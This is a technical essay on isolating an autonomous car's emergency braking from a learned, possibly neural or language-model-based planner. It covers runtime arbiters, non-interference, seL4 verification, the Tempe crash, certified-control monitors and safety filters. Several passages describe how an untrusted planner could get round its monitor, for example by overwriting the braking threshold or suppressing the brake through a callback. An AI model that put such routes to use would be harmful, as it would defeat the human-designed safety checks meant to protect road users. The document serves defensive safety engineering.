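Xronos, the researchers' own middleware, gives every message a logical timestamp and makes receivers process messages in timestamp order. It can do this with a central coordinator that signals each module when no earlier message can still arrive. This method produced no errors in 300,000 runs but greatly increased the delay between sensor and command. Alternatively, each module can wait a fixed time before processing a message. With a 5-millisecond wait, the researchers found no errors when sequences were at least a millisecond apart. At shorter intervals errors occurred, but the receiver could detect them. The wait added less delay than the coordinator, though the delay was not negligible.

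An emergency function should not always wait for complete data. Bateni and colleagues note that braking on incomplete data may be better than waiting, whereas a car about to enter an intersection may do better to wait.

On a vehicle without access control for topics, a faulty planner could publish an empty obstacle list on the topic that the emergency function reads. Canelas and colleagues studied 228 questions from a ROS help forum and found cases in which two modules published conflicting messages on a topic meant for one. In another case, a typing error left a module subscribed to `imu/data` while the sensor published on `imu_data`, so the module never received the data.

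Even reading a topic can interfere with another reader. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ros2probe*, explain that ROS 2's usual middleware sends a separate copy of each message to every subscriber. If each message has size *s* and the publisher sends *f* messages per second, *n* subscribers need a bandwidth of

$$B(n) = n \cdot s \cdot f.$$

For example, a laser scanner that sends one megabyte ten times a second needs 80 megabits per second for each subscriber. A gigabit link can carry at most twelve copies. If the planner is the thirteenth subscriber, the emergency function may lose some of its scans. In the researchers' tests, adding a monitoring tool as a subscriber to a saturated link made the existing subscriber lose 38.5% of its messages.

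The topic graph would not show this fault, because both modules only read the scanner's topic and no edge leads from the planner to the emergency function. Engineers have to add up the bandwidth separately.

Yu and colleagues' tool avoids the problem by listening to the network without subscribing. It reconstructs the topic graph from the packets that modules send to find each other. A vehicle team could compare that graph with the one it derived from the configuration files. Any connection that appears only in the reconstructed graph would reveal an error in the analysis, but a connection that didn't occur during the recording could still occur later.

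### A count of paths in Autoware

Autoware's topic graph is too large to check by eye. In *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*, Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 Autoware packages and found 786 ROS interfaces: 500 publishers, 248 subscriptions and 38 services, which answer requests from other modules.

They also counted 482 paths from an input that an attacker might influence to an output that matters for safety. One path starts at the topic for an external emergency-stop heartbeat, a message that a module sends at regular intervals to show that it is still working. The path then runs through the gate that selects vehicle commands to the emergency command.

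The researchers traced the 482 paths from outside inputs and did not single out the planner, so the figure does not count the ways a planner could disable the brake. They linked inputs to outputs package by package, using heuristics, so some of the paths may carry no real influence and the method may have missed others. They describe the count as neither an upper nor a lower bound.

The researchers then had language models write test programs to confirm the weaknesses. Only 652 of the 2,960 programs compiled, linked and ran, and all 37 crashes occurred in stand-in code that the models had written. The tests therefore confirmed no weaknesses in Autoware and ruled out very few.

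Their list of input checks is more directly useful. Of the 2,274 checks they found, 1,789 test whether a value is in range or past a threshold, and only 22 test whether a message is late or stale. A range check doesn't help when a module stops sending messages, because the last value it sent may still be in range.

### Non-interference and a checked channel

In 1982, the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a property called non-interference, which covers influence by any route. For the vehicle, let *p* be everything the planner outputs, and let *x* be every other input to the system, such as the sensor readings. Let *O*(*x*, *p*) be everything that the protected component observes, including when it observes it. Non-interference requires

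$$O(x, p) = O(x, p') \quad \text{for all } x,\ p \text{ and } p'.$$

In other words, if engineers replaced the planner's outputs with any others and kept everything else the same, the protected component would not notice. (On the road, the planner also changes the sensor readings by moving the car, but the definition holds *x* fixed.)

Non-interference is a claim about pairs of runs, so engineers can test it by replaying the same sensor recording with two different planners and comparing what reaches the emergency function. A difference disproves non-interference, but the test cannot prove it, because a planner they did not try might still produce a difference.

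An emergency function with its own sensors and computer could satisfy the definition. Autoware's emergency braking does not by default, because it reads the controller's predicted path. Engineers can turn that input off, but the function then has only the 10-metre path based on the car's own motion.

The arbiter cannot satisfy the strict definition, because it reads the planner's proposal by design. To satisfy it, the arbiter would have to ignore the planner, and the car would never follow the planner's path.

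Engineers can weaken the definition by allowing one declared channel with a checker on it. Let *c*(*p*) be what the checker passes on when the planner outputs *p*. The weaker requirement is

$$O(x, p) = O(x, p') \quad \text{whenever } c(p) = c(p').$$

The planner can then influence the arbiter only by changing what the checker passes on. Suppose the checker delivers exactly one item every 100 milliseconds, either a path with the right number of points and no invalid numbers, or the value "no valid path". The arbiter receives the same input whether the planner has crashed or is sending a thousand malformed messages, and neither failure can flood the arbiter or make it wait.

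Under what security researchers call an intransitive non-interference policy, the planner may influence the checker and the checker may influence the arbiter, but the planner may not influence the arbiter directly.

Autoware's planning validator is positioned to be such a checker because it receives the planner's path and publishes the version that the controller follows. But the planning component also publishes turn signals, hazard-light commands and diagnostic messages. If any of these reach the arbiter or the emergency function, engineers have to check that channel too or remove it.

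### Memory, timing and communication

ISO 26262 groups interference between software elements into three classes: memory, timing and execution, and the exchange of information. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, lists mechanisms against each class. Some prevent the fault, and others detect it in time to bring the vehicle into a safe state.

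**Memory.** Suppose the planner's decoder writes 101 points into an array with room for 100, and the next value in memory is the emergency function's braking threshold. The last point overwrites that threshold. One defence is to store a second copy of the threshold with every bit inverted and compare the two copies at each reading. A stronger defence is a memory protection unit, hardware that stops a task from writing outside its own memory. ZVEI says that projects at the two highest safety levels typically require one.

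Memory protection does not help where the planner and the arbiter share memory on purpose, for instance to avoid copying large messages. The planner might overwrite a path after the arbiter has found it safe but before the arbiter uses it. The arbiter should first copy the path into private memory, then check and use only the copy.

In the logging example, suppose `flush()` locks the log buffer while it writes to disk, and the emergency function uses the same logger. If the planner's message fills the buffer just before the emergency function logs its own, the emergency function must wait for the disk write to finish. If that takes 200 milliseconds, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels another four metres before it brakes. The call graph shows no violation, because both modules are allowed to call the logger.

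A watchdog, a timer that the emergency function must reset regularly, would detect such a delay. Time partitioning prevents the planner from taking too much processor time. For example, the operating system might reserve 10 milliseconds of every 50 for the emergency function. But the emergency function can't use its slot while it waits for a lock that the planner holds, so it also needs its own logger.

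The planner and the emergency function can compete for memory bandwidth even if they run on separate processor cores. A planner network with five billion one-byte weights that runs ten times a second may read 50 gigabytes of weights every second. If the graphics processor running the planner shares memory chips with the emergency function's core, that core has to wait longer for its data. If these waits slowed an emergency function that normally needs 8 milliseconds of its 10-millisecond slot by 30%, it would overrun. Engineers have to limit the planner's memory traffic or measure the emergency function's running time under the worst traffic the planner can produce.

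**Exchange of information.** The sender can add a checksum and a counter to each message so that the receiver can detect corrupted, repeated or missing messages. A timeout detects a sender that has stopped. These checks don't detect a wrong value in a correctly formed message, so ZVEI also suggests comparing the value with other data. For example, a reported speed of 0 km/h is implausible 20 milliseconds after one of 100 km/h.

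The guideline also includes a simple check on calls. Engineers list the safety-related functions that less critical software may use and put stand-ins for them in a dummy module. They then link the less critical software with that module alone. If the software refers to any other safety-related function, the linker reports an undefined reference.

This check is close to call isolation and needs no special analysis tool. It would catch a planner that refers to `suppress_brake()` directly, but would miss the callback in the logging example.

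### Shared perception, power and hardware

Two components can also fail together even if neither affects the other. Suppose the planner and the emergency function get their list of obstacles from the same neural network. If the network fails to detect a cyclist, the planner drives towards the cyclist and the emergency function does not brake. ISO 26262 classifies this as a common-cause failure, separate from interference. Memory protection and checksums cannot prevent it, because every message arrives intact.

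An end-to-end planner's network already computes much of what an emergency function needs, so developers may be tempted to have the function reuse those results. Retraining the planner would then change how the emergency function behaves, even if the function's code stayed the same. An emergency function that works from raw radar or laser data avoids this dependence, although fog or a dirty windscreen may still affect several sensors at once.

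The planner can also disrupt the emergency function through the power supply and heat they share. When the planner's network starts a large computation, the graphics processor draws more current. If the power supply cannot keep up, the voltage may drop far enough to reset the whole computer, including the emergency function. If the chip overheats, it may slow all its cores, and the emergency function may miss its deadline.

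Arm's *Apply ISO 26262 and ASIL levels* describes a common remedy, the safety island, a part of the computer that runs safety-critical code independently of the main system. An island on the same chip may still depend on the planner's power supply or clock. A separate processor with its own memory, power supply and connection to the brakes removes most of these routes of influence, but it adds cost and still needs a message channel to the planner's computer.

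### What seL4 proves about separation

When the planner and the emergency function share a computer, the operating-system kernel usually enforces the partitions, and a kernel bug could break all of them. Of all kernels, seL4 has the strongest evidence of separation. A program on seL4 can use memory or send a message only if it holds a capability that permits it. The kernel stores these capabilities and checks them at run time, so this works for programs in any language, including C++.

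The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes machine-checked proofs that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as specified. Further proofs show that the kernel stops one program from changing another's data, taking its resources or reading its secrets without permission. According to seL4's documentation, suitably configured components also satisfy intransitive non-interference, the property that the checked channel needs. In more than 15 years of use, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code.

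A vehicle team could put the planner, the checker and the arbiter in separate components and let the planner communicate only with the checker. The proofs would not help if the team mistakenly gave the planner write access to the arbiter's memory. To reduce that risk, some versions of seL4 include a verified program that sets up the access rights from a written description.

The proofs also assume that certain code and hardware they don't cover work correctly. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware itself. A further proof covers the compiled machine code on some processors. Users of other processors still have to trust the C compiler, as Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, points out.

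One of these assumptions has already failed. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* reports a fault in cache maintenance that could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors. It affected verified versions too, because the proofs had assumed that this code was correct. In a vehicle, such a crash would also stop the emergency function.

For a learned planner, the most serious assumption in the proofs is that devices with direct access to memory, such as graphics processors, are absent or behave correctly. A hardware unit called an IOMMU can restrict which memory a device may use, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of seL4 covers IOMMUs. The planner's graphics processor could therefore overwrite the emergency function's memory without violating anything the proofs guarantee. The team would have to verify the graphics driver, which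 is difficult if the supplier keeps the code secret, or find other evidence that the device stays within the planner's memory.

Timing is another gap. seL4 has a real-time version that can limit how much processor time each component uses, but as of the 2026 release, its functional correctness proof was complete for 64-bit RISC-V processors and still in progress for 64-bit Arm, the type in NVIDIA's driving computers. The seL4 Foundation announced in 2026 that the ordinary version's security isolation proofs were complete for 64-bit Arm. The version that runs one kernel across several processor cores is unverified, and developers have found defects in it. The proofs are still far from covering a driving computer with many Arm cores, a graphics processor and strict deadlines.

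### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90, and its factory-fitted emergency braking was off. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains that Volvo's driver-assistance systems switched off automatically whenever Uber's automated driving system was engaged.

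Volvo and Uber switched off the emergency function for two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system might misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent one.

Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the system did not predict that she would enter the car's path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as designed, in case of a false alarm. By then it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

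Uber's emergency response relied on the same faulty classification as its path planning. Volvo's emergency braking used its own radar and camera. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The real result might have been worse, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was meant to handle pedestrians.

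The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by deactivating Volvo's systems without fully replacing them.

In this design, engaging the automated mode switched the brake off even if the planner had no call path to any protected function, so no check on the planner's calls would have flagged the problem. The design could even satisfy non-interference, because a switched-off brake behaves the same way whatever the planner does.

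Engineers therefore need a separate check that the emergency function is on whenever the planner drives. For example, the emergency function could send the arbiter a heartbeat signal every 100 milliseconds, and the arbiter could refuse the planner's commands if the signal stopped. Under this rule, Uber's car could not have driven itself until engineers had resolved the radar and braking conflicts. After the crash, Uber changed its cars so that Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking were available while the automated system drove.

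## Proving that the emergency function works whatever the planner proposes

A planner that cannot call, overwrite or delay the emergency function can still drive the car to a place where braking comes too late.

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Its brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after the command and then slow the car at 6 m/s². The car covers 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 metres during the delay and 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 23.25 metres to stop. If the emergency function orders full braking when an obstacle is 20 metres ahead, only 15.5 metres remain once the brakes take effect. The car hits the obstacle at

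$$\sqrt{15^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 15.5} = \sqrt{39} \approx 6.2\ \text{m/s}.$$

The emergency function worked as designed. The error was the planner's earlier decision to drive at 15 m/s past an obstruction, such as a parked lorry, that hid everything more than 20 metres ahead.

Engineers can prove, under stated assumptions, that the car will not collide if the emergency function takes over while the car still has room to stop. The proof treats the planner as an unknown program, so it holds whatever the planner does.

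### Taking over in time

Researchers call the controller that takes over from the planner the fallback. Here the fallback is the emergency function, which brakes as hard as it can. Let *R* be its recovery region, as in the Simplex architecture: the states from which it can stop the car in time. If the car holds its speed *v* during the delay, and a stationary obstacle is *d* metres ahead, the car is in *R* when

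$$d \ge 0.3\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6}.$$

A car travelling at 15 m/s and 20 metres from the obstacle has not hit anything yet but is already outside *R*. In their review of contingency planning, Zheng and colleagues give the general requirement that from every state in such a set, at least one available command must lead to another state in the set. In this example, that command is full braking.

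The arbiter has to keep the car in *R*. It could run this loop:

```
every 0.1 seconds:
    if braking from the next check onwards would still stop the car in time:
        send the planner's command
    else:
        send full braking until the car stops
```

Once the arbiter passes on a command, it can't intervene for another 0.1 seconds, and the brakes then need 0.3 seconds to take effect. The planner might accelerate throughout those 0.4 seconds. If the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², the arbiter may pass on the planner's command only if the obstacle is at least this far away:

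$$15 \times 0.4 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 0.4^2 + \frac{(15 + 3 \times 0.4)^2}{2 \times 6} = 28.11\ \text{metres}.$$

The proof is an induction over the arbiter's checks. The car starts in *R*, for example because it is parked. Suppose it is in *R* at one check. If the arbiter passes on the planner's command, it has checked that the car will still be in *R* at the next check. If it orders braking, the car stops before the obstacle, by the definition of *R*. The car therefore never leaves *R* and never hits the obstacle, regardless of how the planner chooses its commands.

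*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) applies the same induction to whole trajectories. The vehicle always keeps a verified fail-safe trajectory. It follows a new plan only if it can verify a fail-safe ending for that plan. Otherwise, it follows the old fail-safe trajectory.

A car that stops on a motorway may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses a language model to make driving decisions, therefore requires each fail-safe plan to end in a state that stays safe indefinitely. On a motorway, the car could reach such a state by handing over to an adaptive cruise controller with its own correctness proof.

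### Four premises about the physical world

The induction is only as good as its assumptions about sensing, braking, delay and other road users. Suppose the fallback takes over with exactly 23.25 metres to spare and the car holds 15 m/s during the delay. If one premise is false, the car hits the obstacle:

| Premise | How it might fail | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors never overstate the distance | The obstacle is 3 metres closer than measured | 6.0 m/s |
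| The brakes slow the car at 6 m/s² | A wet road allows only 4 m/s² | 8.7 m/s |
| The brakes take effect within 0.3 seconds | They take 0.6 seconds | 7.3 m/s |
| Nothing enters the space the car needs | A pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead | 9.9 m/s |

Engineers can choose pessimistic values for all four, but the car then has to drive more slowly or leave larger gaps. In the case of the parked lorry, for example, the arbiter has to allow for a stationary object just out of sight, 20 metres ahead. With the values above, it must slow the car to about 12 m/s before anything comes into view.

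### Following a moving car

If the obstacle is another car, the required distance also depends on how hard that car might brake. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a method for deriving rules for such situations. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, describe an RSS rule as a condition paired with a "proper response". As long as the car starts the response while the condition holds, it will not collide. For one car following another, the condition is that the gap exceeds

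$$\frac{v_r + u}{2}\,\rho + \frac{u^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}, \qquad \text{where } u = v_r + a\rho.$$

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's response time, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time, so *u* is the highest speed it can reach before it brakes. The rear car then brakes at *b*, and the front car brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, any gap is enough.

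With a stationary front car and a response time of 0.4 seconds, the formula again gives 28.11 metres. If both cars travel at 15 m/s and the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the required gap is only 14.05 metres. With that gap, if the front car actually brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car may hit it at up to 5.8 m/s.

The gap a car must leave depends heavily on how other vehicles are assumed to move. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) built an arbiter for a one-tenth-scale racing car. The arbiter computes every position the car could reach within a short time, and switches to the fallback if any of them overlaps an obstacle or the region it predicts for an opponent. It predicts that region by assuming that the opponent keeps its speed and direction. Under this assumption, a car could follow another at the same speed with hardly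 any gap, whereas RSS requires a larger gap because the car in front might brake suddenly.

### A proof rule for an unknown planner

Eberhart and colleagues built a logic for proving such designs safe. Its statements have the form

$$A : [P]\ \beta\ [Q] : G.$$

This means that if program *β* starts in a state where *P* holds, and assumption *A* holds throughout, then *G* holds throughout and *Q* holds at the end. In the braking example, *β* is the fallback, *A* contains the four premises, *P* is the condition that the car is in *R*, *Q* that it has stopped, and *G* that it has not collided.

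Let *α* be the planner and *C* the condition under which the arbiter leaves it in control. One rule in the logic derives the safety of the combination from three premises (leaving out some detail about a planner that finishes on its own):

1. *A* : [true] *α* [true] : true. The planner guarantees nothing about where it drives. In the strict version of the rule, its program must eventually end.
2. *A* : [*P*] *β* [*Q*] : *G*. The fallback is safe if it starts in a state where *P* holds.
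3. If *C* has held up to now, *G* still holds now. If *C* has just failed, *P* holds as well, so the fallback can start.

The rule concludes that *G* holds throughout, whether or not the fallback ever takes over. Because of the first premise, the proof can cover a neural network even if the engineers know nothing about how it drives.

In the logic, the fallback takes over the instant *C* fails. Real software checks *C* only at intervals, so engineers have to build in a margin, like the one in the 28.11-metre threshold.

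The arbiter also needs a rule for when to return control. If it returns control as soon as *C* holds again, control could pass back and forth indefinitely and the car might never finish its manoeuvre. Eberhart and colleagues return control only when the condition holds with a larger margin. They also show that the manoeuvre will end if the fallback keeps control permanently after a fixed number of switches or a fixed time.

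They tested a version with two fallbacks in simulation, using a prototype planner from Mazda. The first fallback pulls over and stops on the hard shoulder, but it assumes that other cars hold their speed. If one of them brakes or accelerates, the second fallback takes over, and its only task is to avoid collisions. In one run, the first fallback was accelerating to merge ahead of another car when a different car braked, so the second fallback took over and braked. Once that car stopped braking, the first fallback took control again, completed the merge and stopped in the right place. None of the simulations had a collision, but the proof does not cover collisions in which another car hits the vehicle from behind.

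### Where call isolation enters

The third premise has to hold for every possible run of the planner. It needs call isolation because the planner is a program, and programs can change variables. If the planner could affect only the car's motion, the premise would be easy to show, because a car can move only a limited distance in 0.4 seconds.

In Eberhart and colleagues' example, the planner can write to the variable that records the car's lane. If it could write any value, it could move the car two lanes across in a single step, into the path of another vehicle, before the arbiter could react. They therefore assume that the planner changes the variable by only half a lane at a time, so even an "unknown" planner has to obey some restriction on what it writes.

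On a vehicle, the dangerous variable is the arbiter's threshold, *T*. Let *C* be "*d* is greater than *T*", where *T* is 28.11 metres at 15 m/s. Suppose a chain of calls leads from the planner to `set_brake_threshold()` and sets *T* to zero. *C* then holds until *d* reaches zero. When *C* fails, the car is touching the obstacle and still travelling at 15 m/s. *P* is false at that moment, so the third premise fails, and so does the induction.

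The callback in the logging example breaks the proof differently, by calling `suppress_brake()`. The arbiter may detect the danger at the right distance and order braking, but the car does not brake. The logic cannot express this fault because the handover to the fallback is built into its language, and no statement in *α* can prevent that handover. In a car, the arbiter and the fallback are ordinary code that another function can switch off, so the proof needs call isolation as a separate premise.

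### Evidence supplied by the planner

All these designs depend on the distance to the obstacle, and measuring it reliably may take software too complex to verify. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor cannot simultaneously be simple enough to verify, avoid needless braking and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. They give the example of a simple monitor that brakes whenever 10% of a laser scanner's points are too close. It could miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view, but if the engineers lower the limit to catch motorcycles, the car will brake for snowflakes.

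In the Certified Control architecture, the main controller, which includes the planner, does the difficult processing. It filters snow out of the laser readings, then sends the monitor a certificate containing its proposed action and a selection of the readings. The scanner signs each reading, so the controller cannot invent any. The monitor checks that every selected point lies beyond the stopping distance and that the points cover the lane ahead without large gaps. Any obstacle taller and wider than the permitted gaps would have blocked at least one beam.

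The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti. When they changed the controller so that it also wrongly filtered out the cables, the monitor found a gap in the points and rejected the certificate. The monitor took 32 lines of code and the controller 2,162, including libraries.

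Certified Control still depends on isolation. The certificate's parameters include the stopping distance and the permitted gaps between points. On a vehicle, the monitor would have to read these values from protected memory. A planner that could set them could reduce the stopping distance to one metre and get almost any action approved without calling any protected function.

The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it may miss a tall, thin pole. An end-to-end planner such as Alpamayo mainly outputs a path, so other code would have to find the readings that show the path is clear. A bug in that code could stop the car on an empty road.

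*Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, November 2026) presents certificates that cover a whole journey and the final stop. Its planner, GeoDiff, moves a simulated indoor robot through a doorway and stops it in a small space. A checker divides the journey into segments and verifies that every state in which one segment can end is a permitted starting state for the next. It also verifies braking from every point at which the robot might have to stop early, because proving that the robot can stop safely at its destination does not prove that it can do so halfway through the doorway. The proof is again by induction, this time over segments.

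GeoDiff produced a certificate within 15 seconds for 61 of 139 tasks when the robot had to stop within 5 centimetres of its target. The best conventional planner in the comparison found routes for 119 tasks, but only 13 of those routes passed the checker after conversion. The checker rejects any route it can't verify in time, so some of the rejected routes may have been safe. A car that waited for a certificate before moving would often not move, and an arbiter that checks ten times a second has far less than 15 seconds for each check.

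GeoDiff's checker covers everything up to the final stop, but it depends on a map that marks all occupied space. The Certified Control monitor inspects the sensor readings themselves, though it approves only the next action.

### Results on the road and in simulators

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known road test of a learned planner with a rule-based fallback. The planner was trained on 300 hours of human driving. A rule-based layer checked each proposed path for physical feasibility, traffic violations and likely collisions, and replaced any path that failed with the most similar acceptable one from a set that included emergency stops.

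In simulation, the layer reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, a 95% reduction. The road test in San Francisco covered just over 150 miles with safety drivers on board, and the layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. That distance is too short to confirm the simulated figure, because at 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a 150-mile test would have fewer than one collision on average.

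SafetyNet has no induction proof. Its layer predicts what other road users will do, and the prediction can be wrong. In one simulated failure, the car was close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the layer could not keep a comfortable distance.

Newer results come from simulators. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) hid an obstacle from the learned driving system, which then crashed into it in every run. With a separate safety layer, the car braked to a stop instead. This experiment is the closest to the proof's claim, because the layer prevented the crash even though the planner was completely wrong about the obstacle.

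*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a layer that adjusts a learned planner's output. On 220 routes, it reduced collisions from 117 to 97. The collision rate fell more sharply, from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre, because the cars also got further along their routes. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a safety layer cut the collision rate from 11.76% to 0.34% in a much simpler highway simulator. The size of the reduction evidently depends on the simulator and the planner as well as the layer, so SafetyNet's 95% reduction is a poor guide to what another vehicle would achieve.

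A layer also can't protect people it does not represent. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) describes rules around a frozen driving planner, but the map the rules use does not include cyclists. The paper states that the rules do not replace a safety case.

### Needless braking

An arbiter that always chose the fallback would be perfectly safe, as Musau and colleagues point out, but the car would never reach its destination. Any other arbiter will still sometimes intervene unnecessarily. In the stopping example, the arbiter intervenes when the obstacle is 28.11 metres away, because the planner might accelerate. If it checks the proposal and the car is going to hold its speed, it can wait until the obstacle is 24.75 metres away. The more the arbiter relies on the proposal, the fewer needless stops it makes, but engineers then have to show that the car will carry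 out the proposal.

A correction can happen when no crash was close, because the condition for being in *R* is often stricter than necessary. Meeting it guarantees safety, but a car that fails it may still be safe. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) makes this point about a drone's safety layer. Engineers who count corrections as prevented crashes will overrate the fallback.

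In driving tests, safety layers can make cars too passive or leave them stuck. SafetyNet's layer increased passive driving, in which the car falls well behind the human driver's recorded progress, by 29.5%. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a layer around three learned planners nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals, but in some cases the car avoided a collision by stopping and then found no way to continue. Stalled cars can also make a system look safer than it is. The paper on closed-loop refinement warns that a stalled car may never reach the part of a route where it would collide.

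A car that brakes unnecessarily may cause a crash behind it. Uber's system in Tempe delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. At 15 m/s, such a delay adds 15 metres to the stopping distance, which is a worse problem than unnecessary braking.

There are better ways to reduce needless braking. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that makes the smallest change its rules allow and leaves safe proposals unchanged. The safety layer can also send its constraints to the planner early, so that the planner can replan before the layer has to brake. In a further test of Synergistic Simplex that used this method, the car completed its route in a significant fraction of runs.

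### Planners that rely on the fallback

Engineers can train a planner with the fallback switched on, so that it learns by trial and error without crashing. The fallback is usually a safety filter, which corrects each unsafe action. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) explain in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* why the planner can then be unsafe without the filter. The filter turns many different unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so the planner never experiences what its own proposals would have caused, and it sees few near-collisions to learn from. In their tests with simulated robots, a policy trained with the filter collided in 98% of episodes once they removed it.

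Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, separated the effect of the filter from that of a penalty for unsafe proposals. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal without hitting anything, and they measured its success rate in 1,000 random environments:

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
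| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than an agent that had never had one. Adding a penalty during training fixed most of this problem. Training with the penalty alone worked almost as well, so the penalty accounts for most of the agent's performance without a filter.

Penalizing a planner each time the filter blocks it does not always prevent reliance on the filter. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents played a snake game, and some lost 100 points for each blocked move. In tests without the filter, the agent trained without one still beat all the others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that agents whose filter was gradually switched off during training committed fewer violations than agents that never had one. Gadipudi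 and colleagues trained policies to imitate the filter's corrections in artificial near-collisions. Using only local sensing, these policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes without a filter. Engineers can therefore reduce a planner's reliance on the filter through the way they train it.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) takes the position that a planner's reliance on its filter is not a problem as long as the filter stays on. Training with the filter can also help. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training a simulated quadrotor with a safety layer gave tracking errors 41% to 45% lower than adding the same layer only after training. In *FAITH* (2026), a planner that had not learned to work with its filter performed worse and tended to propose more unsafe actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025)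 proves that a planner trained behind a filter, without any information about it, can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. All of these results assume that the filter is working.

None of these training experiments used a full-scale car. Planners that learn from recordings of human drivers, like SafetyNet's, don't train behind a fallback and so shouldn't learn to rely on it in this way, but their developers might come to rely on it. With its rule-based layer on, SafetyNet's simulated collision rate stayed near zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving, so developers testing only the complete system could hardly tell a good planner from a poor one. They need to test the planner with the fallback off as well, because that is how the car will drive if a fault like the logging callback disables the brake. In simulation, turning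 off SafetyNet's fallback would have raised collisions from 4.6 to 91.5 per 1,000 miles.

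## What regulators and safety standards ask for

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global requirements for automated driving systems. They come in two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both cover level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and more automated ones. Neither covers level 2 systems, such as the one in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, because a human driver remains in charge.

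These rules and the engineering standards used alongside them do not appear to require a proof of call isolation, but such a proof would count as evidence under several of them.

### Where and when the UN rules bind

There are two texts because countries belong to two treaties. No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. In these places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before a manufacturer can sell it. The members recognise each other's approvals (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*).

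GTR No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. The regulation has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each member should begin that process, and that a member that cannot adopt the text must explain why to the forum in writing.

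No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives members six months from 30 July to object to it, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Otherwise it enters into force at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have given notice that they disagree or will not apply it from that date. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, had instead expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

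### What a manufacturer has to show

A manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. Auditors check this system, and Sandhu and colleagues note that the duties extend to suppliers and software developers. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises vehicle regulations, describes proposed guidance on what the authority should look for, including safety principles, a clear governance structure and training plans. A company that relied on call isolation would record in this system who maintains the list of protected functions, who may exempt a call from checking, and how engineers repeat the proof before each release.

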